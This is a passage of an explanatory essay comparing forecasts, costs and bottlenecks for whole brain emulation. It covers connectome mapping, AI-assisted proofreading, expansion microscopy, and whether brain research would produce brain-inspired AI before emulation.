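In a future where the hardware is ready in 2035, scanning in 2041 and neuroscience in 2068, emulation becomes possible in 2068, when the last of the three is ready. Sandberg tried three different projections for computing.

| Computing curve | Median arrival | Middle half of results | Futures in which hardware is never good enough |
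|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% |
| Older data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | None |

The dates are based only on the futures in which emulation arrives. In the main version, it arrives in 80% of the futures Sandberg generated, and by 2064 in half of those, or 40% of the total. He warns against taking the 20% failure rate seriously, and he leaves out the possibility that brains can't be emulated at all.

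In *Computing cost floor soon*, Hanson objected to an early version of the model. Sandberg's curves had the cost of computing reach a permanent floor by about 2040, so in many futures running minds on "floppy proteins" would always be cheaper than running them on factory-made chips. Hanson found that wildly implausible. He also complained that the project's budget never grew, as if the economy had stopped growing. He was right about the floor, but removing it didn't make the forecast date earlier. The exponential curve in the last row has no floor, and it gives the latest date of the three because it follows the slow long-run trend in computing instead of the faster progress after 2000.

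In the main version of Sandberg's forecast, hardware is the last technology to arrive in 56% of futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Those shares probably need revising, because processing power is no longer the main obstacle to a simple human-scale model. The forecast now depends more on neuroscience, the input Sandberg had least evidence for. He says that nobody can know what kind of problem interpreting a scan is until they are well into solving it, and that his results largely restate his guesses.

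Which technology comes last also affects how much warning people would get. If hardware is last, researchers will emulate small animals for years while they wait for computers powerful enough to emulate a human brain. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come after decades of apparent failure, when computers are already cheap enough to run thousands of copies of an emulation or more.

### A billion dollars for a mouse

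Schons based his 2026 estimates on current laboratory costs and conversations with more than 50 researchers. He thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a fish larva's, could take three to eight years and about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

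Schons calls these figures optimistic and gives them very wide margins of error. Either project could easily cost ten times as much. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put a human emulation between the late 2040s and the late 2090s. His human estimate is for a generic brain, built from many people's data, without any particular person's memories.

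The Allen Institute gives the same estimate of three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish, and says a human emulation is probably a few decades away. This isn't independent support, because the institute's article describes the survey that Schons led and that Anton Arkhipov, an institute researcher, co-wrote.

### The price of a wiring map

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Schons calculates that it would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human for a complete map of either brain to cost around a billion dollars.

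From the worm map of 1986 to the mid-2020s, the price halved about every five years. At that pace, getting from $100 to one cent would take another 13 halvings, or nearly 70 years. Even this is optimistic, because mammalian neurons are much larger than those of a fly or a fish. Proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, so Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

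A forecast based on the old pace may be too pessimistic, though, because AI has changed proofreading. Google Research's PATHFINDER uses a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how closely the result's branches and curves resemble those of a real neuron, and it rejects joins that score poorly. Schons says this cuts the human proofreading needed about 80-fold, so that an hour of work covers 67,200 cubic microns of tissue.

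A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, so at that rate it would need:

5 × 10¹¹ / 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours

At $30 an hour, that comes to about $220 million. Without the 80-fold saving it would be about $18 billion, which is within the Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain is 2,400 times larger and would still take around 18 billion hours, or about nine million people working full-time for a year. So PATHFINDER makes a mouse map feasible, but a human map requires software whose output people hardly ever have to check.

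Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that it can be imaged with light microscopes, which cost less than electron microscopes. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water so that it swells to as much as 20 times its original width. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details closer than about 200 nanometres, but in tissue stretched 20-fold, that corresponds to 10 nanometres of the original brain. Fluorescent stains can also show which receptors and other proteins are present. To make tracing easier, E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins. The stains show each combination as a distinct colour, so software can recognise two distant fragments as parts of the same cell.

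*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates what these methods would mean for imaging a human brain:

| Method | Microscope-years needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Expansion, with the microscopes used so far | 900,000 | Not given |
| Expansion, with faster microscopes | 16,000 | $4 billion |

The last row is a projection. The faster microscopes exist, but nobody has yet used them at the resolution needed to trace every neuron. Staining the tissue in several rounds to show more proteins would also multiply the time and cost.

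Schons is more cautious about the total. He expects a first mouse map to cost a few hundred million dollars, assuming that proofreading becomes almost fully automatic. Multiplying by about a thousand, he estimates $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each later one, once the microscopes are paid for. The first map alone would cost more than the "tens of billions" he forecasts for the first human emulation. The $100 billion estimate uses today's prices for microscopes and storage, so the two figures are consistent only if those prices fall a long way by the 2040s.

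Researchers also disagree about how long it would take to map the mouse brain. Schons sees a path to a complete map in about five years for $100 million. MIT's McGovern Institute reports estimates of 10 to 15 years, and notes that mapping the fly's brain took hundreds of scientists six years. The US National Institutes of Health's timeline is closer to the longer estimates. Its programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033.

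### How much of AI's lead is money

The memo on emulation and the AI transition guesses that the fewer than 500 people who work directly on emulation share a few tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI gets hundreds of billions. If the figures are $30 million and $300 billion, AI gets 10,000 times as much.

That gap is recent, and AI's lead began before it. In 2012 the image-recognition network that set off the current boom trained for about a week on two video-game graphics cards. In 2017 the largest of the original transformers trained for three and a half days on eight chips. Meanwhile, the Human Brain Project was spending about 60 million euros a year. Little of that went to emulation in the end, but AI researchers made their early breakthroughs without outspending neuroscience, helped by the much faster experiments Smigrodzki described.

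Money mattered much more after those early networks. Companies got from them to today's models partly by spending far more on chips, data and staff. They could raise this money because AI is useful long before it reaches human level. For example, customers will pay for a translation program that makes some mistakes. Nobody will pay to use a half-finished connectome, so emulation depends on governments and donors until very late in its development, and would even if it needed less new science than AI.

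More money would speed up some parts of emulation much more than others. Scanning mostly requires buying microscopes and hiring people to run them, while finding the rules by which synapses change depends on ideas and slow experiments. Schons's $100 million project for a fly or a fish would be a fairly cheap way to find out whether money or ideas matter more. If a well-funded team with complete recordings and a complete map still couldn't predict how a fly learns, lack of money would no longer explain the field's slow progress.

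### Would brain research produce AI first?

Work on emulation might also speed up brain-inspired AI. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares ordinary AI built from scratch, brain-inspired AI, and emulation. The last two both depend on neuroscience and computing hardware. Brain-inspired AI needs more understanding of the brain's principles, while emulation needs more knowledge of its details, but the same research often supplies both. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that a push for emulation would instead produce brain-inspired AI, which he considered the most dangerous of the three.

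Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that anyone who knows enough about brains to emulate one will already know enough to build an AI from the same principles. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, made a similar argument in a post titled *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Like Smigrodzki, he thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm. He argues that an AI designer needs only that algorithm, while someone emulating a brain must also get right the molecules that carry it out in living cells and everything that particular brain has learned.

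Byrnes also doubts that copying without understanding is practical. He points out that a fast modern computer can't simulate the individual transistors of *Pong*, a game from 1972, at full speed. The simulated 6502 chip was also too slow, running at about a thousandth of the real chip's speed. But this is an objection to fast emulations. As Sandberg notes, a slower emulation needs proportionally less computing power, and a brain running at a thousandth of its normal speed would still be an emulation.

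The fullest version of the argument is an essay from 2026, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers will make progress on emulation gradually, so for years they will be able to emulate some parts of a brain and not others.
2. Some of those parts will be ones that make human brains powerful. Even a single neuron model that stays accurate over long periods might count.
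3. AI developers don't need the result to be human. They can take the parts that work and train the rest for usefulness, which is easier than making it match a person.
4. A powerful AI built from partial knowledge is therefore likely to arrive before any complete emulation.

The third step matters most. Suppose an emulation needs 20 discoveries, each with a 90% chance of being made by some date. The chance of having all 20 by then is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If an AI designer needs only three of them and can train a network to do the rest, the chance is 0.9³, or about 73%. The discoveries wouldn't be independent, but a project that can do without some of them will usually finish before one that needs them all.

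The essay is meant to warn that such an AI could be disastrous, and its author admits to not being an expert in neuroscience. The argument about timing would stand without the warning, but it requires partial emulations to be useful to AI developers, and so far they haven't been. The essay concedes that an emulation that can't learn would be worth about as much as a language model, which companies already have. To be useful, partial knowledge of the brain would have to offer something ordinary AI lacks, such as the ability to learn from much less data. At least one well-funded company, Flourish, is looking for the brain's core algorithm.

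### Connectomes and the one-day estimate

Byrnes nevertheless supports mapping connectomes. In 2023 he argued that a map of the cortex, like an AI's weights, mostly records what has been learned and reveals little about the learning method. Neuroscientists have also already studied the cortex in such detail that a complete map would add little about how it works. He expects a map to reveal far more about the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain hundreds of separate circuits for drives such as hunger and, he suspects, compassion. He hopes that understanding those circuits would help people give AI humane motives.

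If Byrnes is right, brain mapping advances emulation without doing much for brain-inspired AI, and the essay's author partly accepts this. But Byrnes's defence covers only mapping, and an emulation project would also need to know the rules by which synapses change. He thinks that knowledge would let people build a brain-like AI.

The memo puts a number on the whole effect. It multiplies the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience by the share of relevant neuroscience that an investment would pay for. For $100 million spent on emulation, the central guesses are 3% and 7%:

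0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

So the investment would bring AI forward by less than a day for every year it would otherwise have taken. The memo's range is 0.2 to 4 days. The 3% comes partly from a list of major AI inventions, few of which owed much to neuroscience, which fits the history of convolutional networks and transformers.

The low estimate is reasonable for ordinary research, where each study adds a little, but less reliable for a rare breakthrough. The upper end of the memo's range comes from a 20% chance per decade of a brain discovery that brings AI forward by five years, which would save an average of one year per decade. But the memo still assumes that $100 million of emulation research has only a 10% share in any such discovery, and a project designed to find the brain's learning rules might have a much larger share. The author also relied heavily on Claude for the rough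 calculations, which are best treated as a guide to the order of magnitude.

Given these arguments, emulation seems unlikely to come first. If brain research helps AI a great deal, brain-inspired AI will probably arrive before emulation, and if it helps little, ordinary AI will keep its present lead. Emulation would have its best chance if ordinary AI stalled for decades and people learned to measure the brain well enough to copy it but still could not explain how it works.

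### What AI could speed up, and what it couldn't

AI also helps emulation, and PATHFINDER is the clearest example so far. How much more it could help depends on how much of the work happens outside a computer. Let L be the time the laboratory work takes, A the time for analysis and modelling, and s the factor by which AI speeds up the analysis:

total time = L + A/s

If a 20-year project consists of 8 years of laboratory work and 12 years of analysis, AI that makes the analysis ten times faster would shorten the project to 9.2 years. An infinitely fast AI would save only another 1.2 years.

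Schons expects L to remain large. Chemistry limits how fast many steps can go, and dozens of them have to happen in order, so a failure at one delays all the later ones. Researchers also spend years learning to handle tissue, and much of that skill isn't written down.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* asks instead how fast a superhuman AI could do it with ample money and equipment. Tracing and proofreading would cost almost nothing. The remaining steps would have to happen more or less one after another:

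| Step | Time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Scanning, emulating and testing a mouse | 2 to 4 months | Every mistake means preparing and scanning another brain |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Fixing, expanding and staining the tissue takes weeks, however many machines are running |

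The total is 7 to 20 months, and according to the memo, a year or longer is realistic. Detailed simulations of molecules might replace some experiments on neurons, but researchers would still need at least one batch of real experiments to check the simulations. The cost of this step is very uncertain because nobody knows how many measurements it would take. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

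The mouse tests matter because scanning destroys the brain. If researchers scanned a person and then found that they had failed to stain an important protein, they couldn't stain it afterwards. But tests lasting two to four months would miss slower errors, such as a fault in the learning rules that takes years to show.

### Which route forecasters expect first

Few surveys have asked experts to compare the routes directly. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups which research approaches would contribute most to human-level AI. Among respondents from conferences on general AI, 46% chose emulation as one of their answers, but none of the highly cited AI researchers who replied did. The survey came before large language models, when enthusiasts for general AI had less reason to prefer ordinary methods.

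More recent forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates. In October 2025, 434 forecasters on its question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave emulation a 1% chance. To count, an emulation must be lasting, sane and based on a connectome. The question is void if neither route succeeds before 2060, so the 1% is little guide to a world in which ordinary AI stalls and emulation arrives in the 2070s.

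Robin Hanson has bet on emulation against Matthew Barnett. In 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning, according to *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, a forecasting question that Barnett wrote.

Forecasters disagree much more about when emulation will arrive than about whether it or ordinary AI will come first. The Metaculus figure below comes from the question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019).

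| Forecast | Central date for a human emulation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Schons | Late 2040s | Up to 50 years later |
| Sandberg, main version | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 |
| Metaculus, 173 forecasters | 2073 | 2042 to 2207 |
| Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 | 2125 | 2075 to 2200 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions of success. Schons is forecasting the emulation of a generic brain, while the neuroscientists' survey used a much stricter standard. The ranges also aren't directly comparable, because Sandberg's covers the middle half of his results and the neuroscientists' runs from 10% to 90% confidence.

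The memo suggests that emulation could follow within a few years if ordinary AI comes first. Forecasters on a Metaculus question written by will_aldred (2024) are far more doubtful, and put the chance of human mind uploading within five years of AGI at 1%. The two views are compatible, because the memo describes what a determined, well-funded project could do, and there may be no such project. The memo estimates that a human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. The Metaculus forecasters' median is $7,620, but even that is far more than a senior professional's rate of about $200 an hour, and by then an AI would probably do the same work for less.
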